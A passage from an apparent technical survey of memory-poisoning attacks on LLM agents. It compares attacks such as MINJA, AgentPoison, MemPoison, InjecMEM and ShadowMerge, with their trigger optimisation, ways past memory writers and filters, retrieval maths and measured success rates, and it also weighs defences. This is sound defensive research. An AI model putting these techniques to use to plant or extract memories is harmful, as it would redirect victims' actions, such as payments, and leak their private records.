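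Dong and colleagues also varied the amount of legitimate material, with uneven results. Raising the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100 cut attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on the MIMIC-III data, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU and from 98.9% to 97.8% for the shopping agent. Unrelated records may not compete for the same places among the retrieved records. If so, the protection comes from legitimate records on the attacked subject, and the total size of the store matters much less. An attacker could then look for a subject with few records, such as a supplier the firm has just taken on.

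### Contamination with no attacker

A shared memory store can also spread mistakes between honest users. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past twelve months. The agent saves the explanation. When a colleague who means the calendar year asks the same question, the agent applies the saved meaning and gives a wrong answer with no sign that anything has changed.

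Yang and colleagues wrote a set of such conventions, each reasonable for the person who stated it. They paired each with up to three related tasks from other users, keeping only tasks that the agent completed correctly on its own, and ran each pair three times. With raw shared memory, the earlier user's convention changed 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU. In a Slack-style workspace, where the model reads the whole shared conversation, it changed 57.4%. The rate also depended on the type of convention. Rules for handling data, such as rounding costs, affected about two-thirds of runs with the medical agent but only 20% in the workspace, where few answers involve calculation.

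The researchers chose pairs in which the convention would be relevant and wrong, so an office should not expect these rates. The rates do show that the model seldom checks whether another person's rule applies. Rewriting each interaction before storage to remove personal conventions lowered the rate to 6% in the workspace but only to 33% in eICU. The medical agent's memories contain code as well as text, and a local convention can remain in the code.

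Private facts can leak between users in the same way. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a set of experiments that Mudgal and colleagues ran with synthetic users, in which pooled retrieval returned other people's entries. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner, or checking the owner of each returned item could each block the leak.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 saved logins from 99 simulated users and measured how often the top five results for a task included another user's login. This happened for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 combinations of wording, search method and number of results, the rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only partitioning by user eliminated the problem. How much harm results from retrieving another user's memory depends on what the model does with it.

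Yet the agents rarely used those logins. In ordinary retrieval, one model acted in another person's account in either 0 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were phrased. Misuse became common only when So and colleagues removed the user's own login and presented one login belonging to someone else as the user's record. Seven models then used it in 80% to 94% of runs. Writing the owner's name into each saved line cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but writing a wrong name largely brought it back.

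This is a useful second layer. It lowers the third factor in the attack product, the chance that the model acts on a memory it has received. It does little to protect privacy, because the password is already in the prompt.

### Text saved under the victim's own name

None of these measures stops item B, because Ana's assistant saved it under her name, as it would anything it kept from an email or a tool's output. If each user had a separate store, B would be in Ana's. If the system instead checked the owner of each returned item, B would pass because it is recorded as Ana's.

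The filter limits how far a poisoned memory spreads, but it doesn't protect the person whose assistant picked it up. It can even help B slightly, because removing other users' items never lowers the rank of those that remain. A planted text that would have ranked eleventh in a pooled store may rank third in Ana's own. Pooling is still worse, because B could then reach any colleague who asks about Norgate. In a firm of 40 people, one bad page would put all 40 at risk instead of one.

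An attacker can plant text in a personal assistant's memory without the user's login. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker has access to the memory store or to the user's login. Its attack instead feeds corrupted text to the agent through its tools, and the agent saves that text as part of its regular work.

The same gap also lets attackers extract stored memories. In the *Isolated but Exposed* attack, the attacker runs a tool that the victim's assistant calls during normal work. Many agents search memory using the text they have just received, so the tool's reply becomes a search of the victim's memories. The system correctly restricts the results to the victim's own records, but the assistant then passes them to the tool in its next call. The owner filter doesn't prevent this because it relies on the session's identity, regardless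 of who wrote the query. The attack extracted 80.0% of the stored records with unlimited opportunities, and 47.0% when the victim used the tool only 20 times.

Companies already plant memories this way. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they named AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company adds a button for an AI summary to a web page. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contains the summary request and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries.

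Those counts are of attempts, so they don't show how many assistants saved the text or recommended anything because of it. They do show that ordinary businesses use the method for marketing. The method is also a harder case than item B, because the reader clicks the button while logged in and the planted request arrives as the reader's own message. The owner filter lets it through, and a source label that records only the channel would mark it as something the user said.

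### What a team loses by not sharing

The case for pooling memory across users is that people in one organisation keep solving the same problems. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. Adding both private and shared memory raised the completeness of the agents' work by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. It also increased the rate at which information reached people who should not see it, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. Because the comparison was with agents that had no memory, private memory may account for much of the gain in completeness.

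ShareMem, the design in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), shares knowledge of how to do a task but keeps each person's preferences private. After a task, a language model writes what it learned into the user's local memory, with instructions to replace personal values with general descriptions. Only edits accepted into local memory go on to a shared pool. For a new task, the system selects up to five procedures from the local and shared collections combined. It retrieves preferences through a separate channel that the software ties to the current user, so the model can't request anyone else's.

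On Mind2Web, a test of navigating websites, the share of correct steps was as follows.

| Model | No memory (%) | Own memory only (%) | Own memory and shared procedures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 36.8 | 44.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 32.2 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.1 | 45.3 | 47.6 |

A user's own memory adds 6 to 8 points, and sharing memory between users adds another 2.4 to 4.1. This test favors sharing, because no user had any previous experience of the website in question. The gain from sharing shrank to 1.3 points when about half of the relevant experience was already in the user's own memory, and disappeared when nearly all of it was. Long-serving employees therefore lose very little under a strict owner filter, though new employees lose more.

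Sharing preferences as well did not raise average task success above ShareMem's with any of the four models. When the system ranked everyone's preferences by similarity alone, the current user's preferences filled fewer than two of the ten places. A team that pools memories can avoid this crowding by reserving space for each scope. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a design that ranks entries separately within each scope and limits how many characters each scope may add to the prompt.

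Keeping preferences private addresses most of the contamination that Yang and colleagues describe. It does not address MINJA, because the records MINJA plants are worked procedures, which ShareMem shares. Hu and colleagues found that sharing makes the quality of the source more important. When they replaced human demonstrations with an agent's own, often faulty, attempts, results fell by 5.9 points with shared procedures and by 1.5 points with local memory alone. This is partly because the shared procedures concerned the same website and the local ones did not, but a planted procedure would also be on the right subject.

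In another of their tests, a procedure could enter memory only if the task had succeeded completely. This keeps out clumsy entries, but it would not stop a procedure that finishes the job and also sends a copy of the result to an outsider, unless the test of success included checking for the copy. Lin and colleagues describe systems that repeat the security check when an agent moves a private memory into a shared store, because permission to keep a record for one person doesn't mean others should act on it. With this check, Ana's firm could share its procedure for confirming a supplier's bank details while keeping each account number in the memory of the person who pays it.

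## Ranking by semantic similarity and keywords

After the owner filter runs, Ana's true answer (A), the planted answer (B), the harmless web fact (C) and the hobby (E) are all still eligible. Most systems then rank the eligible items by how closely their text matches the question. An outsider who writes a web page controls its wording, and under this criterion, wording that closely matches the question is enough to get the text retrieved.

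If the system admits k items, B is among them whenever it is more similar to the question than the kth most similar legitimate item. Ana's legitimate items have similarities of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.12, so B's similarity must exceed 0.62 when k = 1, 0.48 when k = 2 and only 0.12 when k = 3.

The attacker usually knows neither these numbers nor the exact question, and may not know which embedding model the system uses. Some published attacks get around this by simply restating the expected question. Others fill a text with cues for a whole topic, and some optimise the text against an embedding model.

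### Restating the question

The simplest planted text repeats the expected question and adds a false answer. Similar attacks predate attacks on memory. PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues (2025), planted documents, each aimed at a chosen question, in the fixed collection that a question-answering system searches. A memory system, unlike a fixed collection, may rewrite the attacker's wording.

*ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests the plain approach on two memory systems, Mem0 and A-Mem. A-Mem saves each memory as a note with keywords, tags and links to other notes. The attacker knows which questions to target but can only talk to the assistant, and cannot see the memory store or the search results. The questions come from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, and the systems retrieve ten memories for each question. The table shows the change in F1, which here measures how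 much the wording of the assistant's answer overlaps with that of the correct answer.

| Model | Memory system | Adapted PoisonedRAG (%) | One planted memory per question (%) | Two per question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | A-Mem | −7.1 | −40.2 | −46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mem0 | −4.2 | −44.1 | −53.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | A-Mem | −13.4 | −46.5 | −61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mem0 | −6.1 | −48.4 | −53.6 |
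| GPT-oss 20B | A-Mem | −7.2 | −48.4 | −55.5 |
| GPT-oss 20B | Mem0 | −13.1 | −51.6 | −56.7 |

Planting one memory per question cut F1 by 40% to 52%, and planting a second lowered it by another 5 to 15 points. The drop shows that the answers got worse, but it doesn't show whether they matched the attacker's version.

With one memory planted for each question, Mem0 retrieved at least one planted memory for 98.6% of questions. This figure includes cases where the retrieved memory was written for a different question, so the share of questions for which Mem0 retrieved the matching memory can't be higher than 98.6% and may be well below it.

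Piehl and colleagues also tested an attacker who has seen past conversations but can't predict the questions. This attacker plants distorted copies of existing memories. On Mem0, copies that deny any knowledge of the subject lowered F1 by 72.9%, and copies that contradict the facts lowered it by 50.1%. On A-Mem, they lowered F1 by 13.9% and 10.1%, respectively.

Even copies with their words shuffled into random order lowered Mem0's performance by 38.4%. A shuffled sentence makes no clear false claim, but it can take a place that a useful memory would have filled. Piehl and colleagues suggest that similar-looking text can also lead Mem0's update step to change or delete a correct memory. The pipeline described in Mem0's documentation only adds facts, so this may no longer be possible there.

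### Cues for a whole topic

An attacker may know only that Ana will ask about payments at some point. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planted text designed for this situation. The attacker interacts with the assistant once and cannot access the memory store or its embedding model.

They mainly attacked MemoryOS, a system that files past exchanges into segments by topic. It compares an exchange p with a segment g using both meaning and keywords:

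sim(p, g) = λ cos(p, g) + (1 − λ) J(p, g)

J is the number of keywords the two have in common divided by the number of distinct keywords across the two, and λ sets the balance. A later search picks the best-matching segments first and then the best exchanges within them. To be retrieved, a planted exchange therefore has to be in one of the selected segments as well as match the question.

The text that Tian and colleagues planted names a topic, gives a few words that often occur in questions about it, and lists typical requests. This variety moves the text's embedding towards the centre of the topic, while the individual words raise its keyword score. The attacker does not need to tune any of this to a particular search method. A second part of the text, a string optimised to make the model produce a set reply, affects whether the model acts on the memory.

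For comparison, they planted an ordinary paragraph about the target topic. They filled the store with conversations from 19 subject areas, planted one exchange, and kept adding conversations on other subjects while asking roughly 50 questions on the target topic. The table shows how often the planted exchange reached the prompt, averaged over the 19 areas.

| Planted text | First question (%) | First 10 questions (%) | First 50 questions (%) |
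|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph on the topic | 58.1 | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| Topical cues | 61.4 | 42.6 | 35.4 |

The paragraph and the cues are retrieved at almost the same rate at first, but the paragraph is soon retrieved only rarely. If the figures are averages over the questions asked so far, the paragraph was retrieved for about 5% of questions 11 to 50 and the cues for about 34%. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of exchanges on the topic. The conversations they added were on other subjects, so the new competing exchanges were presumably the test questions and their answers. This fits the MINJA results, in which adding unrelated records often made little difference.

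Tian and colleagues' overall success rates match the product of the rates at each stage, as described earlier. MemoryOS retrieved the planted exchange for 46.5% of questions (the mean of the three figures in the table's bottom row), and in those cases the model gave the attacker's reply 76.6% of the time, so the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time overall. On MemGPT, which also keeps the original text of past interactions, the corresponding rates were 37.2%, 48.6% and 18.1%. When the MemoryOS store held real users' conversations instead of synthetic ones, the system retrieved the planted exchange for the first question in 64.7% of health cases and 60.0% of finance cases.

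An attacker needs more access to achieve the success rates than the retrieval rates, because tuning the second part requires the model's weights. A string tuned on one 7-billion-parameter model had no effect on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions from the same family, although tuning on two sizes at once restored some of the effect. The attack also suits systems that save the original text. A system that condenses each exchange into a few facts might discard a list of cues, a case Tian and colleagues leave to future work.

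### Optimising text against an embedding model

The most laborious method works out the wording mathematically. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for agents with a memory or document store. The attack is a backdoor that stays inactive until a question contains a short string called the trigger. Each planted record pairs an ordinary question that includes the trigger with an example of the harmful action.

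The attack searches for a trigger that moves any question containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. Let e(q, x) be the embedding of question q with trigger x added, c₁ to c_N the centres of the clusters that ordinary questions form, and ē(x) the average embedding of the questions with the trigger. The search minimises this quantity:

−mean |e(q, x) − cₙ| + λ · mean |e(q, x) − ē(x)|

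The first mean is taken over questions and cluster centres, and its minus sign favours triggers that move questions away from ordinary ones. The second is taken over questions and penalises spread among those with the trigger, so that they land close together. The planted records also contain the trigger, so they lie in the same region and become the nearest neighbours of any question with it. Two constraints keep the text fluent and ensure the model takes the harmful action. The algorithm improves the trigger by swapping one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

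Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker can write records directly into the store and has full access to the embedding model. They tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent. With under 0.1% of the store poisoned, the system retrieved a planted record for 82% of questions containing the trigger, and the attack succeeded end to end in 63% of cases. Performance on ordinary questions fell by less than 1%. Triggers tuned on one embedding model also worked on others, including a commercial model that the researchers could only query.

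Assuming that an attacker can write directly to a memory system is generous, because a language model usually decides what to save. In May 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues published *MemPoison* (not Gao and colleagues' benchmark of the same name), an attack built to get past this step. They found that the model can defeat AgentPoison by dropping the trigger as noise, saving the trigger and the false claim as separate memories, or paraphrasing the trigger until it no longer works.

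The MemPoison attack puts the trigger and the claim into one sentence that makes sense only with both. It also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because memory writers tend to copy names exactly. The rest of the optimisation resembles AgentPoison's, and it uses a local embedding model that need not be the same as the victim's. The attacker needs only a normal conversation with an assistant whose memory several people share, or a web page or email that the victim's own assistant will read.

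Wang and colleagues gave three agents (personal, medical and financial) 2,000 ordinary memories each and planted one. The table averages their results across the agents for questions that contain the trigger. "Ranked first" means the planted memory was the top search result.

| Memory system | MemPoison attack: ranked first (%) | MemPoison attack: changed the answer (%) | AgentPoison: ranked first (%) | AgentPoison: changed the answer (%) |
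|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store, no rewriting | 95 | 95 | 62 | 55 |
| A-Mem | 93 | 90 | 25 | 15 |
| LangMem | 83 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Mem0 | 96 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

LangMem and Mem0 almost completely stop a version of AgentPoison adapted to work through conversation, but they do little to stop an attack designed to account for a memory writer. With that attack's full design, the injected memory ranked first 96% of the time on Mem0. This fell to 37% without the term that clusters the embeddings, 58% without the term that separates them from ordinary text, 59% without the resemblance to a name, and zero without a sentence linking the trigger to the claim.

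A larger store gave no protection against MemPoison, whose planted memory still ranked first for over 95% of questions when the number of ordinary memories grew from 1,000 to 7,000. InjecMEM's planted text did worse as the store grew because it shares its topic with legitimate memories, whereas the MemPoison trigger creates a separate region of the embedding space with no competing memories.

These rates apply only when the trigger is present, and Ana's question about Norgate doesn't contain it. If one request in fifty contained the trigger, a 96% retrieval rate on those requests would mean retrieval on about 2% of all requests. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in a page or email that the user later asks the assistant to process. This can affect retrieval only if the system searches memory using that text, so a system that searches only once, with the user's request, before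 the page or email arrives would not be exposed.

The choice of embedding model also matters. Some models give a high similarity score even to two unrelated texts. Wang and colleagues measured this on 5,000 random pairs of texts and found that the models with the highest scores tended to be the easiest to attack. They compared only a handful of models, so the trend may have other causes, but a developer can run the same similarity check on any model in a few minutes.

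Optimised text can look odd, so one possible defence is to filter by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the strictest threshold stopped AgentPoison completely and cut MemPoison's success rate to 40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions was only 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest threshold. Tian and colleagues could block InjecMEM completely only with a threshold that also rejected 71.8% of harmless exchanges. Perplexity filtering does little against attacks in plain language. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, filtering by perplexity alone lowered attack success only from 62.6% to 58.6%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 94.4% to 61.3%.

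Rephrasing stops only some attacks. Wang and colleagues had a language model reword both the memories and the user's questions. This reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero, although Chen and colleagues had reported that AgentPoison's triggers resist rephrasing. MemPoison still succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases, presumably because the rewording model also left names unchanged.

### How far one planted text can reach

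Ranking by similarity limits the retrieval of a planted text to questions near its subject. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly by planting their false statements without a trigger. The memory systems saved at least 87% of the statements, but no statement ranked first for any test question, probably because few of the questions were on the same subject as the statements.

Geometry explains the limit. Take n questions and suppose that every pair has similarity c. A text that is equally similar to all of them can reach at most this similarity:

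√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For ten questions on unrelated subjects, with c = 0, the limit is 0.32, so an item as relevant as A, at 0.62, would easily outrank such a text. If the embedding model gives even unrelated questions a similarity of 0.7, the limit rises to 0.85. A text in the middle then outranks every unrelated memory, which would score around 0.7, and ranks below only the memories that are about the question. It can fill any places those memories leave empty. This may be part of the reason such embedding models are easier to attack.

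A broad topic lies between these extremes, since questions about a topic such as health or payments resemble one another to some degree. InjecMEM uses this resemblance in its list of cues, and Tian and colleagues report little effect on questions about other topics. An attacker can make the effect last longer by combining good retrieval with a record that renews itself through later memory updates, as in the Zombie Agents attack.

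The limit does little to protect Ana. An attacker who wants to redirect a payment to Norgate does not need the memory to appear when she asks about her hobby. A narrow text is also easier to write, and Ana is less likely to notice it because it stays out of unrelated answers.

### Adding keyword search

Embeddings capture meaning fairly well but can blur exact terms such as invoice numbers and company names. Many systems therefore run a keyword search alongside the embedding search, a combination called hybrid retrieval. The usual keyword score is BM25. With common settings, each word w in the question that also appears in a memory adds this amount to the memory's score:

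IDF(w) × 2.2f / (f + 1.2(0.25 + 0.75L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the memory, and L is the memory's length divided by the average length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. For a store of N memories, n of which contain the word, a common version is:

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose Ana's store has grown to 1,000 memories, with the supplier's name, "Norgate", in 5 of them and "account" in 100. The two words have weights of 5.2 and 2.3, so a match on "Norgate" counts more than twice as much as a match on "account". In a memory of average length, a word that occurs once adds exactly its weight. A word that occurs three times adds 1.57 times its weight, and further repetition can never raise this above 2.2 times.

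Keyword scoring penalises long memories. In a memory five times the average length, a single occurrence of a word adds only 38% of that word's weight. This lowers the scores of long lists of cues, but not enough to rule them out, because a long text may match many more of the question's words. A short sentence that repeats the question matches nearly all of them without a length penalty, while Ana's own passing remark about Norgate may match only one or two.

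The system then has to combine two lists whose scores use different scales. Reciprocal-rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only each item's position in each list:

fused score = 1 / (60 + rank by embedding) + 1 / (60 + rank by keyword)

The constant 60 reduces the advantage of first place, so that agreement between the lists matters more than winning one of them.

| Item | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Fused score |
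|---|---|---|---|
| Text phrased like the question | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 |
| Fairly good match in both lists | 5 | 5 | 0.0308 |
| Text tuned only to embeddings | 1 | 40 | 0.0264 |
| Text that appears in the embedding list alone | 1 | None | 0.0164 |

A text that ranks first by embedding but fortieth by keyword ends up below one that ranks fifth in both. If the first text shares no words with the question, it is missing from the keyword list and ends up below every text that ranks 61st or better in both. Fusion thus penalises text whose embedding resembles the question's but whose words don't. Text that repeats the question gets the highest possible score and is also the easiest to write.

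Wang and colleagues suggest that hybrid retrieval might weaken their attack when the victim uses an unfamiliar embedding model, but they did not test this. It may not help much, because they designed the trigger to survive rewriting, so it appears word for word in both the question and the planted memory. In a store of about 2,000 memories, a word found in only one of them has a BM25 weight of 7.2. A trigger made of two or three such words would probably put the planted memory at the top of the keyword list as well. Hybrid retrieval should be more useful against optimised text that shares no trigger with the question.

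### Why hybrid retrieval did worse on Mem0

Gao and colleagues ran their benchmark on Mem0 with 50, 200 or 500 background records. They compared semantic search using the embedding model BGE-M3 with a hybrid search that combined BGE-M3 and BM25 keyword rankings by reciprocal-rank fusion, with the constant set to 60. Each search retrieved three memories. The table shows the percentage of attacks that changed the answer to the attacker's target, averaged across the benchmark's three levels and weighted by the number of attacks at each.

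| Model | Background records | Embeddings only (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 37.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 200 | 28.3 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 | 20.7 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 39.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 | 200 | 30.2 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 500 | 21.4 | 43.1 |

Hybrid retrieval made the attacks 1.7 to 2 times as successful in every setting. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, so the keyword list brought in planted records without finding more of the useful ones.

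The difference was largest for L2 attacks, whose fragments do harm only when the system retrieves them together. With GPT-5 and 500 background records, their success rate rose from 8.1% to 40.7%. The fragments describe the same thing, such as a company's environment for releasing software, so both they and the question tend to include its name. A keyword search can find all the fragments through that name, but an embedding search may rank one lower because they cover different details, such as speed and an address.

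Fusion also can't penalise the benchmark's attacks. They are ordinary sentences about the subject of the later question and weren't tuned against an embedding model, so they match the question in both words and meaning.

The way the benchmark was built may exaggerate the difference. Its main results come from ranking records by the words they share with the question. While reviewing the cases, Gao and colleagues rewrote or dropped many L2 attacks whose fragments failed to work together after retrieval. If they checked this with the same word-based ranking, the remaining attacks are ones that a keyword search finds easily. They also left out background records that closely resembled the attacked case, which would compete with the planted text in a real store. The result is good evidence that adding keywords to the ranking can increase injection risk, but the size of the effect may differ in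 other stores.

InjecMEM provides some independent support. Its cues work against MemoryOS, which already ranks memories by both embeddings and keyword overlap, because they satisfy both criteria. Tian and colleagues didn't test the same system without keywords, so their results don't show whether the mixture made the attack easier or harder. Hybrid retrieval is useful for exact matches on names and invoice numbers, but developers should not count it as a defence against planted text.

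The risk also depends on how a system combines the two lists. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), Srivastava and He attack an agent that looks up its past experiences by both methods and takes the union of the results. Their planted records describe tasks that appear to have gone well and need no trigger. Under a union, an item has to rank high in only one list, and a low rank in the other doesn't count against it. The text that ranked 1st and 40th is therefore retrieved, while fusion might have left it out.

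A union also gives the attacker two chances. If a planted text has an independent 30% chance of reaching the top of each list, a union admits it 51% of the time, while a rule that requires a high place in both lists admits it 9% of the time. But the chances are not independent for a text like B, which resembles Ana's question in both wording and meaning. B would rank near the top of both lists, and the stricter rule would be more likely to remove Ana's own casually worded answer than B.

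## Retrieving by entity and by graph links

Some memory systems store facts about entities such as Norgate in a knowledge graph, whereas a keyword search only matches the name as a string of letters. Zep's *Context Graph overview* defines a fact as two entities and the relationship between them, such as a person loving a brand of shoes. The entities are the graph's nodes and the relationships are its links. To answer a question, the system finds the entities named in the question and collects the facts attached to them. It may then follow links to other entities.

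A planted instruction may disappear when the system turns text into facts. But a planted claim that survives is stored with an entity, and the system can follow links to that entity and add the claim to prompts for which no direct search would have retrieved it.

### How Graphiti turns messages into facts

Zep builds its graphs with Graphiti, an open-source framework that Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Zep*. Graphiti processes each new message as follows:

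1. It saves the message unchanged, as an "episode".
2. A language model lists the people, firms and other things the message mentions, using the previous four messages as context. The speaker always counts as an entity.
3. For each name, the system looks for similar entities already in the graph, by embedding and by keyword. A language model decides whether the new name refers to one of them. If it does, the system merges the two and updates the entity's name and summary.
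4. A language model writes down the facts that connect two of the listed entities. Each fact gets a short relation type, such as "works for", and a fuller sentence.
5. A language model compares each new fact with related older ones. If two contradict each other, Graphiti ends the older fact at the time when the newer one began.

Ana's memories might then look like this, with item A as her true answer and item B as the planted one.

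| Item | Fact in the graph | Valid | Links from Norgate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The true account pays Norgate | From 30 days ago to 2 days ago | 1 |
| B | The false account pays Norgate | From 2 days ago | 1 |
| C | A harmless fact about Norgate | From 10 days ago | 1 |
| E | Ana has a hobby | From 1 hour ago | 2, through Ana |

The attacker only had to name the supplier and state a relationship to get B into this position. The rest of B's wording matters much less than it does under similarity ranking. In the store of 1,000 memories from the keyword example, five mention Norgate, including B, so in a search that starts from Norgate, B competes with four other memories instead of 999. If the system returns up to ten facts about an entity, it returns all five however B is phrased. Names also tend to stay the same when text is paraphrased, which the MemPoison attack exploits.

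Step 5 makes matters worse for Ana. B is newer than A, so if the language model labels the two facts contradictory, Graphiti records that A stopped being true two days ago. Graphiti returns each fact with its dates, so even if both reach the prompt, A, the true one, appears there as expired.

Graphiti can search by embedding, by keyword and by following links from chosen nodes or recent episodes. In Zep's current service, following links is optional and can start from up to five nodes or episodes. One optional ranking method orders results by their distance from a chosen node. If that node were Norgate, A and B would rank equally.

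### What extraction drops

Graphiti prompts a language model to extract facts that connect two distinct entities, and not to create nodes for actions. A command addressed to the assistant doesn't fit this form well, so the model may leave it out. The search that Zep recommends for most applications returns facts, summaries and other derived text, but never the original messages. If a developer searches episodes instead, the search returns the original messages, including any planted command.

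The protection is partial even without episodes. Every fact includes a sentence in ordinary language, and every entity has a written summary, so a command can still be retrieved as a paraphrase. A false claim like B is kept in full, because "this account pays Norgate" is the kind of statement the system looks for.

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a graph hinders PoisonedRAG, an ordinary attack that plants false answers. They compared conventional retrieval with two graph systems, GraphRAG and LightRAG, using fixed document collections rather than memory stores. They also built their own attack for graphs, GragPoison. Each of the four sets had about 300 questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage answered wrongly.

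| Questions | Conventional retrieval, PoisonedRAG (%) | LightRAG, PoisonedRAG (%) | GraphRAG, PoisonedRAG (%) | GraphRAG, GragPoison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 89.2 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 56.8 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 96.4 |

GraphRAG lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by 11 to 31 percentage points. Liang and colleagues give two reasons. The language model that extracts facts may omit the false claim, or correct it when its input also contains the true text. GraphRAG also ranks relations higher when their entities have many links, and an entity that appears only in the planted text has few. *KEPo* (2026), which presents another attack on such systems, similarly reports that ordinary poisoning produces isolated subgraphs that rank low.

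GragPoison removed GraphRAG's advantage, making it about as vulnerable as conventional retrieval is to PoisonedRAG, and slightly more vulnerable on three of the four datasets. The attacker can add documents but cannot see the graph, and uses a language model to infer which relations the expected questions depend on. For instance, how to detect a piece of malware and how to stop it both depend on the technique it uses, so one false statement about that technique can corrupt both answers. The attacker presents the false statement as a recent change so that it doesn't simply contradict the true one. The attacker also plants sentences that connect the false entity, here the wrong technique, to five supporting entities, because having more links raises its rank.

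Using three supporting relations instead of none raised the attack's success rate by 40% to 60%. The attack also needed less text than PoisonedRAG, because each false relation affected 2 to 3.5 questions on average.

These success rates count every wrong answer, including those to any questions the system would have got wrong without an attack. But a more direct measure gave similar results. The false relation appeared in GraphRAG's reasoning for 81% to 96% of the questions.

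### ShadowMerge: a rival fact on the same node

An attacker using GragPoison needs access to the documents, but the attacker in *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has only an ordinary account with an assistant whose memory graph several users share. The attacker sends one message, which the system processes like any other. The message is meant to create a fact with the same entity and type of relation as a true one, but a different value.

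The attacker prepares the message in three stages, using public data and models to imitate the parts of the system that are out of sight:

- choose an entity from the expected question that related questions will probably also lead to;
- choose a relation that the system will probably treat as equivalent to the true one, and a value that conflicts with it;
- search for a natural wording from which the system will extract this fact and which later searches will find.

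Luo and colleagues tested the attack on Mem0's graph memory, using GPT-5.5 to extract facts and answer questions. Each of the 113 trials began with 20 interactions on other subjects and one true statement about the target entity, followed by the attacker's message. The researchers then asked five questions related to the target, and the system retrieved ten relations for each. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's goal.

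| Attack | Medical questions (%) | Shopping (%) | Tool use (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 35.0 | 44.1 | 7.6 | 28.9 |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| GragPoison, adapted | 13.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |

The adapted attacks also had to work through ordinary messages, which puts GragPoison at a disadvantage because it was designed for attackers who control documents. The plain claim is a more useful comparison, and it succeeded less than a third as often as ShadowMerge. Naming an entity therefore does not guarantee success in a graph. The system may not extract the claim, may attach it to a different entity, or may record a relation that doesn't compete with the true one.

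Nearly all of ShadowMerge's failures happened before the model saw the attacker's statement. The system recorded the statement and attached it to the right entity in 95.8% of cases, and retrieved it in 94.8%. Once it was in the prompt, the model followed it about 99% of the time. The graph also contained the true statement, but the attacker's was always newer, which may have helped the attack.

In a smaller sample of 30 entities, rewording the attacker's message before storage did not change the average success rate, which was 91.3% either way. A paraphrase normally keeps the entity, the relation and the value, which are all the attack needs. But leaving out any of the three preparation stages cut the success rate to between 54% and 57%.

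Luo and colleagues also ran a small check on Graphiti, with ten entities from the tool-use tasks. Graphiti recorded the false fact every time but attached it to the right entity and retrieved it in only 80% of cases. The attack succeeded in 80%, compared with 92% on Mem0. That is a gap of six answers out of 50, so it is weak evidence that Graphiti is safer.

An owner filter would stop ShadowMerge as tested, but it wouldn't block the same kind of fact extracted from a web page into Ana's private graph. The test graphs were also small. Doubling the background interactions to 40 left the success rate at 90%, but a graph built over years could hold many more true facts about the same entity.

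### Following links to an item that search would miss

A-Mem, the system of linked notes that ER-MIA attacked, connects whole memories instead of entities. Each note keeps the original text (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A-Mem*), so a planted instruction survives where Graphiti might drop it. For each new note, the system finds the most similar existing notes and uses a language model to decide which of them to link to it.

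The model can also rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of those neighbours, and the rewritten note replaces the old one. A planted note can therefore change how the system describes a true one. A-Mem computes a note's embedding from these fields as well as from its text, so if the system updates the embedding after a rewrite, the true note could become easier or harder to find in later searches.

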